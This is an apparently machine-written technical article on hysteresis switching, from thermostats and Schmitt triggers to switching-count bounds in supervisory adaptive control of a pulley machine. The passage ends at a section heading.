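# Hysteresis switching among controllers, modes, goals and plans

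## Two thresholds instead of one: thermostats, deadbands and Schmitt triggers

Hysteresis switching is a way of repeatedly choosing among options without flipping back and forth between them. The system keeps its current option until another is better by a set amount. Engineers use this method in heaters, electronic circuits and automatic controllers. Similar rules describe how long an animal stays with one activity, and when a robot or software agent should drop one plan for another. The word hysteresis comes from the Greek for lagging behind. The physicist James Alfred Ewing introduced it in 1881 for magnets, whose state depends on past magnetic fields as well as the present one. A household thermostat's state also depends on its past.

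### A heater with one threshold

A heater that can only be fully on or fully off has to keep a room at 20 °C. The obvious rule turns it on whenever the thermometer shows less than 20 °C and off whenever it shows more. *Relay Control*, a set of course notes on process control, writes this rule as one line of code. A candidate is any controller, mode, goal or plan that a system can choose, so the candidates here are "on" and "off". The candidate now in use is the incumbent. The one-threshold rule ignores the incumbent. At 19.9 °C it gives "on" whether the heater has been running for an hour or has been off. A rule that always picks the candidate that looks best now is called memoryless.

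Once the room reaches 20 °C, the heater turns off as soon as the temperature passes the threshold and on again as soon as the room cools slightly. The rule sets no minimum time between switches, so the heater switches as fast as the thermometer, the relay or the computer's clock allows. This very rapid switching back and forth between candidates is called chattering, and it can happen even without noise. *Hysteresis*, a tutorial on the modelling language Modelica, shows it in a noise-free simulation of a small heated object that starts 5 degrees above its target. The object cools to the target in about 0.2 seconds, and from then on the heater switches so often that the plot of its output looks like a filled rectangle. The simulation also takes a very long time to finish, because the software has to process every switch.

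*Relay Control* gives two causes of chattering, a process that responds strongly to its controller and a noisy sensor. A single threshold handles sensor noise especially badly because the rule holds the room at the temperature where the smallest measuring error changes the decision.

### The second threshold

Most thermostats avoid this by splitting the threshold in two. The heater comes on when the temperature falls to 19.5 °C and goes off when it rises to 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures it carries on with whatever it was doing. With d for the distance from the target to either threshold (0.5 °C here), the rule has three cases:

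- on, if the temperature is at or below the target minus d;
- off, if the temperature is at or above the target plus d;
- otherwise, the same as at the previous step.

The third case is new because it depends on the past. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, and the temperature alone doesn't determine which. In switching, hysteresis means that the present choice depends on the past choice, so switching away and switching back happen at different points. An exercise in *Relay Control* asks students to draw heater power as a function of temperature, for a target of 50 and a d of 3, and to say whether the function is unique. It isn't, because between 47 and 53 the graph has two branches, one for a heater that was already on and one for a heater that was off. *Hysteresis* explains that an ordinary "if" statement cannot express this rule because it considers only the current state of the system.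 The program has to store the heater's setting and change it only when the temperature passes an outer threshold.

The thermostat also fits a more general form, in which each candidate has a score and lower scores are better. Suppose the score of "on" is the temperature minus 20, and the score of "off" is 20 minus the temperature. A memoryless rule picks the lower score, so it switches at 20 °C. With hysteresis, a rival replaces the incumbent only when its score is lower by at least 1. If the heater is running at 20.3 °C, "on" scores 0.3 and "off" scores −0.3, a lead of only 0.6, so the heater stays on. At 20.5 °C the lead reaches 1 and the heater turns off. The required lead is the margin, and with these scores it equals the distance between the two thresholds. The rule is now defined by scores rather than temperature, and it works for any number of candidates.

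### Forty minutes on, forty minutes off

How often does such a thermostat switch? Suppose that the room would settle at 5 °C with the heater off and at 35 °C with the heater on, and that its time constant is 10 hours. The time constant is how long the room takes to close about 63 per cent of the gap between its present temperature and the temperature at which it would settle. After t hours, the temperature is

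T(t) = T_final + (T_start − T_final) · e^(−t/10).

While the heater runs, the room warms from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and its distance from 35 °C shrinks from 15.5 to 14.5 degrees. That takes 10 × ln(15.5/14.5) = 0.667 hours, or 40 minutes. While the heater is off, the room cools back to 19.5 °C, and its distance from 5 °C shrinks from 15.5 to 14.5 degrees, which takes another 40 minutes. The heater therefore completes 18 cycles a day and switches 36 times. A computer that applied the one-threshold rule once a second could switch it up to 86,400 times a day.

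With thresholds at 19.75 and 20.25 °C, half as far apart, each phase lasts 10 × ln(15.25/14.75) hours, or 20 minutes, and the heater switches 72 times a day. For bands this narrow, the time between switches is nearly proportional to the width. A band of 0.01 °C would leave 24 seconds between switches, and as the width approaches zero the heater chatters again. Home heating systems typically have a d of 0.5 to 1 °F (roughly 0.3 to 0.6 °C), according to *Relay Control*, so the 0.5 °C in the example is an ordinary setting.

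The thresholds fix the range of temperatures, but the timing depends on the weather. On a colder day the same room might settle at −5 °C unheated and 25 °C heated. The heater then runs for two hours and is off for 24 minutes, a longer cycle than the first one. Switching is most frequent when the heater must run about half the time, because the room then warms and cools fairly quickly. On very cold or very mild days, one of the two phases takes a long time.

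Neither setting can hold the room at 20 °C, so the heater has to keep switching between them for as long as the cold lasts. The band only determines how often it switches.

*Relay Control* offers a second cure, which it calls "deadtime", that forbids another switch for a fixed period after each one. The usual name in control theory is dwell time. It limits how often the heater can switch but, unlike a band, not how far the temperature can drift before the heater responds. With a single threshold at 20 °C and a dwell time of ten minutes, the example room would drift by about a quarter of a degree between switches, much as it would with a narrow band. But if someone opens a window just after the heater has gone off, the room cools past 20 °C and keeps cooling, because the heater stays off until the ten minutes are up. A band would have turned the heater back on at 19.5 °C, however soon the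 room reached that temperature.

### Deadband and hysteresis

Many engineers, and *Relay Control*, use "deadband", "dead zone" and "hysteresis" interchangeably, but distinguishing them is useful. A deadband is a range of input in which a controller takes no new action. A thermostat that runs both a heater and an air conditioner needs one, or the two machines would work against each other around a shared target. It might heat below 20 °C, cool above 24 °C, and run neither in between.

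In this plain form the deadband has no memory, so at 21 °C both machines are off whatever happened earlier. It separates heating from cooling, but without memory the heater still turns on and off at the same threshold, 20 °C. On a cold day the room sits at that temperature, and the heater can still chatter.

In *Sequential Logic Circuits II*, a laboratory exercise from AGH, a technical university in Kraków, students build a thermostat with separate on and off thresholds for heating and cooling. Heating starts below 20 °C and stops above 22 °C, and cooling starts above 24 °C and stops below 22 °C.

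| Room temperature | Deadband alone | Deadband with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 °C | Heat | Heat |
| 20 to 22 °C | Neither | Heat if already heating, otherwise neither |
| 22 to 24 °C | Neither | Cool if already cooling, otherwise neither |
| Above 24 °C | Cool | Cool |

Only the right-hand column depends on which mode is currently active. If both machines are idle, neither starts while the room drifts between 20 and 24 °C, which is the deadband. Hysteresis keeps a heater that came on at 19.9 °C running until the room reaches 22 °C.

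### The Schmitt trigger

The same problem occurs in electronics, on a much faster scale. A comparator is a circuit whose output goes to one of two extremes depending on which of two voltages is higher. *Operational Amplifier Circuits* (Chaniotakis and Cory, 2006), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a comparator made from an amplifier that multiplies the difference between its two inputs by 200,000. With supplies of plus and minus 10 volts, a difference of 50 millionths of a volt drives the output to its limit, so the comparator effectively has a single threshold.

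Chaniotakis and Cory illustrate the problem with a smoke alarm. It has two pairs of lamps and light sensors, one in a sealed chamber and the other in a chamber open to the air. When smoke dims the light in the open chamber, the voltage from that sensor rises above the reference voltage from the sealed one, and the alarm sounds. If electrical noise or somebody fanning the air near the detector then makes the signal dip, the alarm stops although the smoke is still there, and starts again a moment later. To prevent this, Chaniotakis and Cory want an "immunity band", a range of voltages in which the output can keep either value. A Schmitt trigger is the circuit that provides this band.

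It works by positive feedback: part of the output returns to the input and reinforces whatever the output is already doing. In the non-inverting version, whose output goes high when the signal goes high, the signal reaches the amplifier's plus input through a resistor R1. The output reaches the same point through a second resistor R2, and the minus input stays at 0 volts. The voltage at the plus input is then a weighted average of signal and output:

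V₊ = V_in · R2/(R1 + R2) + V_out · R1/(R1 + R2).

The output flips when V₊ passes through zero, which happens when V_in = −(R1/R2) · V_out. V_out is always at one of two saturation voltages, the highest and the lowest that the amplifier can deliver, so the circuit has two thresholds. If the saturation voltages are equal and opposite, the thresholds are at plus and minus (R1/R2) times their magnitude.

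Let R1 be 10 kilohms, R2 100 kilohms and the saturation voltage 10 volts, which puts the thresholds at +1 and −1 volt. The output starts at −10 volts and the signal at 0, so the feedback holds the plus input at about −0.9 volts. As the signal rises, so does the plus input, which reaches zero when the signal reaches 1 volt. Any further rise makes the output climb, which lifts the plus input and drives the output higher still. *Schmitt Triggers Circuits*, lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, points out that this would never stop with infinite power; in a real circuit it stops at the supply voltage. The output is now at +10 volts, and the plus input has jumped from 0 to about 1.8 volts. The signal must fall by 2 volts, to −1, to switch the output back. A wobble of a few tenths of a volt, which would have flipped a plain comparator repeatedly, does not switch the output.

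The circuit's only memory of its current state is its output voltage, which the resistors use to shift the threshold. Designers can widen the band, and they can also move it without changing its width by applying a reference voltage to the minus input. In the inverting version, where the signal goes to the minus input, the thresholds are at plus and minus R1/(R1 + R2) times the saturation voltage, or about 0.91 volts either side of zero for the same two resistors. Chaniotakis and Cory use the width of the band to mean the whole distance between the thresholds, while the d in *Relay Control* is half that distance, and "a hysteresis of 1 volt" on a data sheet may mean either.

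The notes also describe an electrical version of the thermostat. A resistor connects the output of an inverting Schmitt trigger back to its signal input, and a capacitor connects that input to ground. The capacitor charges towards the high output voltage until it reaches the upper threshold. The output then switches low, and the capacitor discharges towards the low output voltage until it reaches the lower threshold, where the output switches high again. This cycle produces a steady square wave. Its timing follows the same formula used to calculate the heater's 40 minutes, with the capacitor in place of the room.

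The circuit is named after Otto Schmitt, an American who studied physics, zoology and mathematics together. *The Schmitt Trigger*, on the electronics site All About Circuits, dates the idea to 1934, when Schmitt was working on the nervous system and built a vacuum-tube circuit that behaved like a nerve. The Bakken Museum in Minneapolis owns the prototype, a doctoral project from 1937 that stands over six feet tall. The museum's *Schmitt Trigger* traces the circuit to the nerves of squid, which switch on at one level of stimulation and off at another, and says it was first called the "nerve computer". According to *Schmitt, Otto Herbert, 1913-*, an entry in the archival database SNAC, Schmitt's first article, in 1931, was on controlling temperature with a vacuum tube, and the trigger design was published in January 1938 as "A Thermionic Trigger". Schmitt did not patent it. *Otto H. Schmitt*,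 a memorial by two colleagues (Schwan and Geselowitz, 2002), explains that the radio company RCA had infringed an earlier patent of Schmitt's, that a lawsuit would have cost $20,000, and that Schmitt, embittered, left many later inventions unpatented.

Maynard Hecht's patent *Electronic trigger circuit* (1952) treated the gap between the two thresholds as a defect and called it "back-lash". In the Schmitt circuit that Hecht measured, the gap was about 0.35 volts, a serious uncertainty when the user needs to know exactly when a weak signal passes a given level. Users had been amplifying their signals first so that the gap would matter less. Weakening the feedback narrows the gap, but Hecht found that weakening it too far turns the sudden jump in the output into a gentle slope, and the circuit no longer works as a switch. Adding one resistor brought the gap below 0.02 volts and kept the jump,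 though the narrower gap is an improvement only when the signal is clean.

### Matching the band to the noise

The right width for the band depends first on the noise. Suppose the true signal is steady and midway between the two thresholds, each a distance b away, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Each false upward switch requires the noise to rise past b at least once, so the rate of false upward switches can't exceed the rate at which the noise rises past b. The same holds for downward switches. The middle of the band is the worst place for the signal to be, because repeated switching requires the noise to reach both thresholds, and a signal closer to one is farther from the other.

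Rice (1944), in *Mathematical Analysis of Random Noise*, worked out the crossing rate at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Noise passes upwards through the level b at a rate of

rate(b) = rate(0) · exp(−b²/2s²),

where rate(0), the rate of upward crossings through the noise's own average, depends on how fast the noise fluctuates. For noise that contains all frequencies equally up to a sharp cutoff, rate(0) is about 0.58 times the cutoff frequency. With a cutoff of 10 hertz the formula gives these figures:

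| Distance b to the threshold | Fraction of crossings left | Average wait for one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 seconds |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 0.29 seconds |
| 2 s | 0.14 | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 s | 0.011 | 16 seconds |
| 4 s | 0.00034 | 8.6 minutes |
| 5 s | 0.0000037 | 13 hours |
| 6 s | 0.000000015 | 132 days |

Widening the band from zero to one standard deviation hardly helps. Each further step reduces crossings by a much larger factor than the one before, because the exponent contains the square of b. For example, if the Schmitt trigger has thresholds at plus and minus 1 volt and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 volts, the thresholds are five standard deviations out. Replacing the 10-kilohm resistor with a 12-kilohm one moves them to 1.2 volts, or six standard deviations, and cuts the crossings by a factor of about 245. The exponential never reaches zero, so no finite width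 removes every false switch. A designer has to choose a tolerable rate and calculate b from it. Finding the best width given penalties for switching and delay is a separate calculation.

Physicists use the formula this way for particle detectors, which register a hit whenever a pulse exceeds a threshold. Spieler (2001), in *Radiation Detectors and Signal Processing*, solves it for the threshold that gives a chosen rate of false hits. At a fixed ratio of threshold to noise, the rate of false hits is proportional to the bandwidth, so a fast detector needs a higher ratio than a slow one with the same noise. Spieler also describes how to check the formula on real hardware by raising the threshold in steps, counting the false hits, and plotting the logarithm of the count against the square of the threshold. If the noise is Gaussian, the points fall on a straight line whose slope gives the noise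 level, which is 1,320 electrons of charge in Spieler's example. Details of the filter shift the line up or down without changing its slope, so the exponential in the formula is reliable but rate(0) is only approximate.

This calculation assumes Gaussian noise. The person fanning the smoke detector instead produces one large, slow dip, and the only protection against that is a lower threshold below the bottom of the dip.

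Rice found that rate(0) fails for broadband noise smoothed by one resistor and one capacitor, a very common filter. The formula gives an infinite number of zero crossings per second, and the noise behaves like a curve that is continuous but too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Rice expected that real circuits would always smooth out the finest wiggles, so the true number would be finite, though very large. With two thresholds, any band wider than zero keeps the number of switches finite over any finite period, even in theory. A continuous signal can cross a single level infinitely often in one second, but within any finite period there is a shortest time in which it can travel between two separate levels.

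## Switching among many candidates, and why it stops

Unlike the thermostat, which has to keep switching, many systems can stop once they find a candidate that is good enough. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a motor that turns a set of pulleys through a flexible transmission. The load on the last pulley can change, and a controller designed for half load fails to keep the unloaded machine stable. Landau and colleagues therefore modelled the machine at no load, half load and full load, and designed a controller for each. The computer is not given the load, so it has to choose a controller based on how the machine behaves.

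In the simplest version, the computer runs all three models alongside the real machine. Each model receives the same commands as the motor and predicts the angle of the last pulley. The computer squares the difference between each prediction and the measured angle and adds the result to that model's running total, which control engineers call a monitoring signal. This total is the candidate's score, and the model with the lowest total has predicted best so far.

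### The rule as a loop

The hysteresis switching algorithm works with any number of candidates:

1. Start with the candidate that has the lowest score.
2. Keep the incumbent running and update every score.
3. Compare the incumbent's score with the lowest score.
4. If the gap has reached the margin, switch to the candidate with the lowest score. Either way, go back to step 2.

The table shows six updates of the loop, with invented scores. The margin is 10 per cent, so the computer switches only when the incumbent's score is at least 1.1 times the lowest score.

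| Update | No load | Half load | Full load | Memoryless choice | Choice with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 | No load | No load |
| 1 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | Half load | No load |
| 2 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | No load | No load |
| 3 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 18.0 | Half load | No load |
| 4 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 19.0 | Half load | Half load |
| 5 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 19.5 | No load | Half load |
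| 6 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 19.6 | No load | No load |

The memoryless rule switches four times and the loop switches twice. At update 1 the half-load model is ahead, but the incumbent's score of 13 is below the threshold of 1.1 × 12.5 = 13.75, so the loop doesn't switch. At update 4 the incumbent's score has passed the threshold of 1.1 × 14.2 = 15.62, so the loop switches. *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) gives the same step-by-step loop for choosing among the controllers of a robotic boat.

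### Fixed and percentage margins

The margin can be a fixed amount or a percentage. Writing h for the margin, the two versions switch under these conditions:

- additive: incumbent's score ≥ lowest score + h;
- multiplicative: incumbent's score ≥ (1 + h) × lowest score.

Middleton, Goodwin, Hill and Mayne published the additive rule in 1988. *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (Morse, Mayne and Goodwin, 1992) applied it to a wider range of controllers. João Hespanha introduced the multiplicative rule in a 1998 doctoral thesis. *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) calls the rule "scale-independent" because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves its choices unchanged.

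The additive rule lacks this property. In the table, a fixed margin of 1.5 would produce the same two switches as the 10 per cent margin. But if the computer measured angles in tenths of a degree instead of degrees, every squared error would be 100 times larger. A margin of 1.5 would then be negligible, and the additive rule would switch four times, like the memoryless one. The designer can adjust the margin for a change of units, but the scale of the running totals also changes as they grow.

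Suppose that two models are equally accurate and that their errors are independent Gaussian noise. The difference between their totals is then a random walk. It repeatedly reaches any fixed margin in both directions, so the additive rule never stops switching. But the typical difference grows only with the square root of time, while the totals grow in proportion to time. After 100 updates the difference is typically about 20 per cent of either total, and after 10,000 updates about 2 per cent. The difference therefore eventually stays below a 10 per cent margin, and the multiplicative rule settles on one model.

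A percentage margin also makes the rule less sensitive to small improvements when scores are large. Landau and colleagues explain that the rule detects large errors quickly but does not switch to a better controller if the improvement is not significant.

### Why a candidate can return only so often

Under certain conditions, the loop must stop switching, in whatever order the candidates take the lead. The first condition is that no score ever falls, which is true of a running total of squares. The proof follows one candidate from the moment the computer adopts it. In the table, for example, it adopts the half-load controller at a score of 14.2.

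1. At that moment 14.2 is the lowest score of all.
2. Scores never fall, so every rival's score stays at or above 14.2.
3. The computer drops the half-load controller only when its score is at least 1.1 times the lowest rival's. Its score must therefore have reached at least 1.1 × 14.2, or 15.62.
4. That score cannot fall either, so it will still be at least 15.62 if the computer ever adopts the half-load controller again.

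A candidate can therefore be adopted again only if its score is at least 10 per cent higher than when it was last adopted. After being readopted k times, its score is at least 1.1^k times what it was when first adopted.

The second condition is that at least one candidate's score stays below some limit forever. This happens, for example, if one model matches the machine exactly and its prediction errors die out. Suppose the limit is 100. The computer adopts only the candidate with the lowest score, so it can never adopt one whose score is above 100. A candidate first adopted at a score of 1 can return at most 48 times, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If there are finitely many candidates, switching must end, because each can return only finitely many times. The designer doesn't need to know which candidate's score stays below the limit or what the limit is.

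The same argument works for a fixed margin, except that the score must grow by h before each return, rather than by a factor of 1 + h. Alhajri and Safonov state this version as a lemma in *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control*, with four conditions: scores never fall, one candidate's score stays bounded, the set of candidates is finite, and the margin is positive.

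The controller in use affects how the machine moves and therefore the scores of all the models, which the thermostat example doesn't show. A proof that assumed well-behaved scores only for the switches that actually occur would be close to assuming its conclusion. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, avoids this by requiring the conditions to hold for every possible sequence of switches. Running totals of squares always meet the first condition, because a square is never negative whichever controller is in use.

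Mitra and Liberzon, in *Stability of Hybrid Automata with Average Dwell Time*, rewrote the argument as a series of statements that remain true through every switch and every interval between switches. One of these statements describes the growth by a factor of 1 + h at each return. They checked the statements by hand, but chose this form so that theorem-proving software could eventually check them.

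The candidate that remains when switching ends may not be the correct one. If the motor is at rest, all three models may correctly predict that it will stay at rest. Their scores then stop growing, and whichever controller is in use stays in use. The proof guarantees only that the final candidate's score stays bounded and never exceeds the lowest score by more than the margin allows. It does not show that the final controller keeps the machine stable.

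### A ceiling on the number of switches

Counting the returns gives a limit on the total number of switches, N. For m candidates and a multiplicative margin h, Hespanha and colleagues prove that

N ≤ 1 + m + (m / log(1 + h)) · log(final score of any one candidate / lowest initial score).

The fraction inside the second logarithm is the total growth available, and log(1 + h) is the growth that each return uses up. The formula includes the factor m because every candidate can make its own returns. It holds for any candidate's final score, so the lowest final score gives the tightest limit.

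With three candidates and a hundredfold ratio between the final and initial scores, the formula gives these figures:

| Margin | Most times the computer can adopt one candidate | Ceiling on switches among three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 1,392 |
| 10% | 49 | 148 |
| 50% | 12 | 38 |
| 100% | 7 | 23 |

The last column is slightly more than three times the middle one, because the formula adds 1 and does not round down each candidate's share. Raising the margin from 1 to 10 per cent removes more than 1,200 possible switches, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent removes only 15. At 100 per cent, the computer keeps an incumbent until the incumbent's total error is twice the best rival's.

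These figures are upper limits, and the actual number of switches can be much lower. In the six-update example, the lowest score rises from 10 to 16.2. The formula allows 19 switches, but the loop made two. The number of switches comes near the limit only if the scores grow in an especially unfavourable order. Suppose all three candidates start at 1 and only the incumbent's score grows. Each time the incumbent's score rises 10 per cent above the lowest rival's, the computer switches to that rival. By the time the lowest score reaches 100, the computer has switched 98 times, about two thirds of the limit of 148. Usually, all the models accumulate errors together, and the bad ones' scores soon rise too far above the lowest for those models to be adopted again.

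The limit on the number of switches rises slowly, with the logarithm of the ratio of scores. With three candidates and a 10 per cent margin, each doubling of the ratio allows about 22 more switches. The limit rises faster with the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the same margin and a hundredfold ratio, it is 494 switches.

A digital computer also limits switching because it takes time to calculate. According to Morse, this partly removes the need for hysteresis, which was originally meant to prevent infinitely fast switching. But this limit is much looser than the formula's, which allows 148 switches in total. A computer that updates its choice 100 times a second could make that many in a second and a half.

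Hespanha and colleagues also limit how much error can build up during switching. They sum the growth in each candidate's score while that candidate is in use. With m candidates and a margin of h, the sum cannot exceed m times the difference between (1 + h) times any one candidate's final score and the lowest initial score. For three candidates, a 10 per cent margin and scores growing from 1 to 100, the limit is 3 × (110 − 1), or 327. This matters because limiting the number of switches would not by itself stop the machine from running for long periods under controllers whose models predicted badly.

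### Scores that can fall

The thermostat keeps switching because it doesn't meet the first condition. It has two candidates, a fixed margin and scores that stay within narrow limits, yet it switches 36 times a day. Its scores rise and fall with the temperature, so it can switch back to a candidate whose score is no higher than before. An agent's estimates of how long its plans will take can rise and fall in the same way.

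Morse's version of the lemma for the additive rule allows scores to fall. It requires only that every score approach a limit, which may be infinite, and that at least one score stay bounded. Candidates whose scores go to infinity eventually stay above the bounded one, and the computer never adopts them again. The remaining scores settle until none can move by as much as half the margin. From then on, no rival can overtake the incumbent by a full margin, and switching ends. This argument does not show how many switches happen before then.

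If the scores never settle, it is still possible to count switches by adding up how far they move. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on organising AI agents for scientific research, does this for a system that switches between two modes at an upper and a lower threshold. The number of switches is at most

1 + (total movement of the true value) / (distance between thresholds − 2 × largest measuring error),

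provided that the distance between the thresholds is more than twice the largest error. Total movement counts rises and falls alike. The thermostat's room goes up and down by 1 °C 18 times a day, a total of 36 °C, and its thresholds are 1 °C apart. With a perfect thermometer the formula allows 37 switches, one more than the actual number. If the thermometer could be wrong by 0.1 °C, the same temperatures would allow 46. *Eureka* also gives a minimum time between opposite switches, found by dividing the same effective distance by the fastest possible change. The room never changes by more than 1.55 °C an hour, which implies at least 39 minutes between switches, and the actual time is 40. This bound does not make switching stop, but it ties the number of switches to real changes in temperature rather than to noise.

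Discounting old errors also makes scores fall. Engineers discount them because otherwise any persistent noise makes the total grow without limit, and after a long run the total responds very slowly to a change in the load. If the computer multiplies every score by 0.9 at each update before adding the new squared error, a model with a score of 20 and no new error drops to 18, which breaks the first condition.

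Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse solve this in *Bounds on the Number of Switchings with Scale-Independent Hysteresis* by using the fact that rescaling all the scores together doesn't change any choice made under the multiplicative rule. Dividing every score by 0.9 after one update, by 0.81 after two, and so on, cancels the discount, so the 18 becomes 20 again and the rescaled scores never fall. The ceiling therefore applies to the rescaled scores. Only the proof uses them, and the computer doesn't need to do the division because the choices are the same either way. This doesn't work with an additive margin, because dividing the scores would change the margin's size relative to them.

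Rescaling works only for scores that discount every past error at the same rate. The score used by Landau and colleagues adds a separate term for the present error to a discounted sum of past squared errors. This term makes the computer respond faster to a sudden change in the load, but it can drop to zero from one update to the next. The score can then fall even after rescaling, so the ceiling no longer applies.

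### Scores that all keep growing

The second condition fails if every model goes on making errors. Suppose that two candidates' scores start at 1, only the incumbent's score grows, and the margin is 10 per cent. The computer switches to the second candidate when the first's score reaches 1.1, and back to the first when the second's score reaches 1.21. The switching continues for ever because both scores grow without limit, even though neither ever falls.

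In practice, noise or the lack of an exactly correct model can keep every score growing. But the second condition isn't necessary for switching to stop. The totals for the two equally accurate models with Gaussian errors both grew forever, and the multiplicative rule still settled on one model. Switching can also stop in systems with random disturbances. *Stabilization of jump-diffusion stochastic differential equations by hysteresis switching* (2025) adapts scale-independent switching to systems disturbed by random noise and sudden jumps. Under its assumptions, switching ends after a finite number of switches with probability one.

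The formula can be applied from any starting moment, so it limits how many switches can happen in a given period even when switching never ends. For undiscounted totals that grow steadily, each doubling of the running time doubles the ratio of scores. With three candidates and a 10 per cent margin, this allows about 22 more switches, so switching becomes rarer over time. With forgetting, the rescaled scores grow exponentially under persistent noise, and the limit on the number of switches rises in proportion to time. Switching can then continue indefinitely, but its average rate is limited, which Hespanha and colleagues call "slow-on-the-average".

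### Scores that start at zero

A percentage margin doesn't prevent switching when scores are zero, because ten per cent of zero is zero. If two candidates both have a score of zero, the condition for switching is already true, and the loop can switch back and forth without any time passing. Requiring a strictly positive gap would fix the tie, but scores that start near zero would still allow many switches. Two candidates that repeatedly overtake each other by 10 per cent can switch about 145 times as their scores rise from one millionth to 1, or about 290 times if they start from a millionth of a millionth. As the starting score approaches zero, the ratio in the formula grows without limit, and so does the maximum number of switches.

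The usual remedy is to add a small positive constant c to every score. Rearranging the multiplicative condition shows what this does. The computer now switches when

incumbent's total ≥ (1 + h) × lowest total + h · c.

When the totals are near zero, the last term dominates, so the rule behaves as if it had a fixed margin of h · c. When the totals are large, that term hardly matters, and the margin is a percentage again. A large c makes the rule insensitive to early evidence. With c equal to 1 and a 10 per cent margin, a model with a total error of 0.05 stays in use even if a rival's total is 0.01, a fifth as large.

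The constant also weakens the guarantee when combined with forgetting. Rescaling multiplies the constant too, so every rescaled score grows forever and the proof that switching ends no longer works. To prove that switching ends without noise, Hespanha and colleagues set the constant to zero and start the scores above zero instead. With noise, they use a positive constant and prove only a limit on the average rate of switching. The additive rule needs no constant because its margin does not depend on the size of the scores.

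### Grouping a continuum of models

The proof limits how often the computer can return to a candidate, but not how many candidates it can try for the first time. Suppose infinitely many candidates start with a score of 1. Each keeps that score until the computer adopts it, then rises to 1.1, and the computer switches to an unused one. One further candidate always scores 1.05. All scores start above zero, none falls, and at least one stays bounded, yet switching never stops. The computer never adopts the candidate at 1.05 because there is always an unused one at 1.

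This is a practical problem because the load on a pulley can take any value between no load and full load, not just three, so there is a continuum of models, each with its own score. *Hierarchical hysteresis switching* (Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse) solves this by dividing the continuum into a finite number of groups, with one controller for each. Each group must be small enough for its controller to handle every model in it. A group's score is the lowest score of any model in it, and the computer switches controllers only when the current group's score is at least (1 + h) times the lowest score of all.

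Suppose the load can be anything from 0 to 10 kilograms, and the groups cover 0 to 3, 3 to 7 and 7 to 10 kilograms. The computer is using the controller for the lightest group. The model for 3.2 kilograms now has the lowest score, 50, and the best model in the lightest group, the one for 3 kilograms, has a score of 52. With a 10 per cent margin the threshold is 55, so the computer keeps the controller. The best estimate of the load can move back and forth across the 3-kilogram boundary without causing a switch. If the load is really 5 kilograms, the lightest group's best score should keep growing faster than the lowest score overall, and the computer switches once the gap reaches 10 per cent.

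If the scores in a group never fall, the lowest of them can't fall either, so the earlier proof applies to groups unchanged. In the formula, m becomes the number of groups, however many models each contains. The best model within a group may change continually, but this doesn't count as a switch because the controller stays the same. Dividing the range more finely makes each controller's task easier but raises the upper limit on the number of switches.

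The computer does not have to run infinitely many models to find the lowest score. Take a very simple model in which the output y is an unknown number p times the input u. The total squared error for any p is

Σ(y − pu)² = Σy² − 2p · Σuy + p² · Σu².

The three sums on the right do not depend on p, so the computer can calculate the score of any p by keeping only those sums up to date. The lowest score is at p = Σuy / Σu². Hespanha and colleagues use a matrix of such sums in the same way for more complicated models. When the unknown parameters enter a model linearly, finding their best values often means solving a polynomial equation. In other cases the search can be harder, which is another reason to keep the groups small.

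Alhajri and Safonov cite a proof by Stefanovic and Safonov that the additive rule also stops switching among an ungrouped continuum of controllers if any two within some fixed distance of each other always have scores that differ by less than a chosen amount. A controller whose score has become too high then rules out its close neighbours as well, and a bounded range has room for only a finite number of such neighbourhoods.

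Alhajri and Safonov show that a continuum of controllers sometimes needs no margin. They wanted to remove the margin because it slows the response and leaves the final score up to h above the lowest. Their proof requires scores that never fall, at least one controller with a bounded score, and a bowl-shaped graph of scores, in which each controller's score exceeds the lowest by at least an amount that depends on its distance from the best controller. Whenever the best controller changes, the lowest score must therefore rise by at least an amount that depends on the distance between the old and new ones. The lowest score can never exceed the bounded one, so these changes shrink towards zero and the choice converges, even though the computer follows the best controller at every instant. The bowl shape requires input signals varied enough to tell the models apart. It also rules out two distant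 controllers with nearly equal scores, the situation that makes a memoryless rule chatter between separate candidates.

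## Supervisory adaptive control: from few switches to stability

A limit on the number of switches does not keep a machine under control. The computer in the pulley example could switch three times, settle on a controller that makes the oscillations grow, and still stay within the limit. Supervisory adaptive control solves this problem. It deals with a process (the system being controlled) that depends on numbers not known in advance, such as a load or a gain. As with the pulleys, the designer prepares a controller for each of several possible processes, and a program called the supervisor decides which one to connect.

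The older alternative keeps adjusting a single model and redesigns the controller to match. Landau and colleagues simulated it on the pulley machine, starting at full load and removing the load in two steps. The first step did little harm, because the full-load controller also stabilises the machine at half load. After the second, the half-load controller made the unloaded machine unstable, and the model adjusted to the change only once the errors were large. By then the output had passed 2 volts, or 90 degrees of rotation, where a safety switch stops the real machine. When the control system could choose among three fixed models and one adjustable one, the real machine kept following its target through the same two steps.

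### From measurement to command

The signal passes through four parts and back to the start:

1. The multi-estimator takes the latest measurement and the latest command and predicts the output once for each model. If a model is right and there is no noise, its prediction converges to the measurement, whichever controller is in use.
2. The monitoring signal generator turns each model's prediction errors into a score.
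3. The switching logic compares the scores and applies the margin.
4. The multi-controller calculates the next command with the chosen controller. The motor moves, and the sensor's next reading goes to the multi-estimator.

With forgetting at rate λ and a small positive constant c, the score of a model at time t is

score(t) = c + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−s)) · error(s)² ds.

An error made s seconds ago therefore counts e^(−λs) times as much as a present one.

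The first and last parts can be built without running a separate system for each model or controller. In Hespanha and colleagues' design, all the models share one set of filtered signals, and each prediction is a different weighted sum of them. The controllers share their internal memory in the same way, so a switch changes the coefficients but not the memory. Running every controller separately in the background would be risky, because the internal values of an unstable one could grow without limit while it was disconnected.

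### Acting on the best prediction

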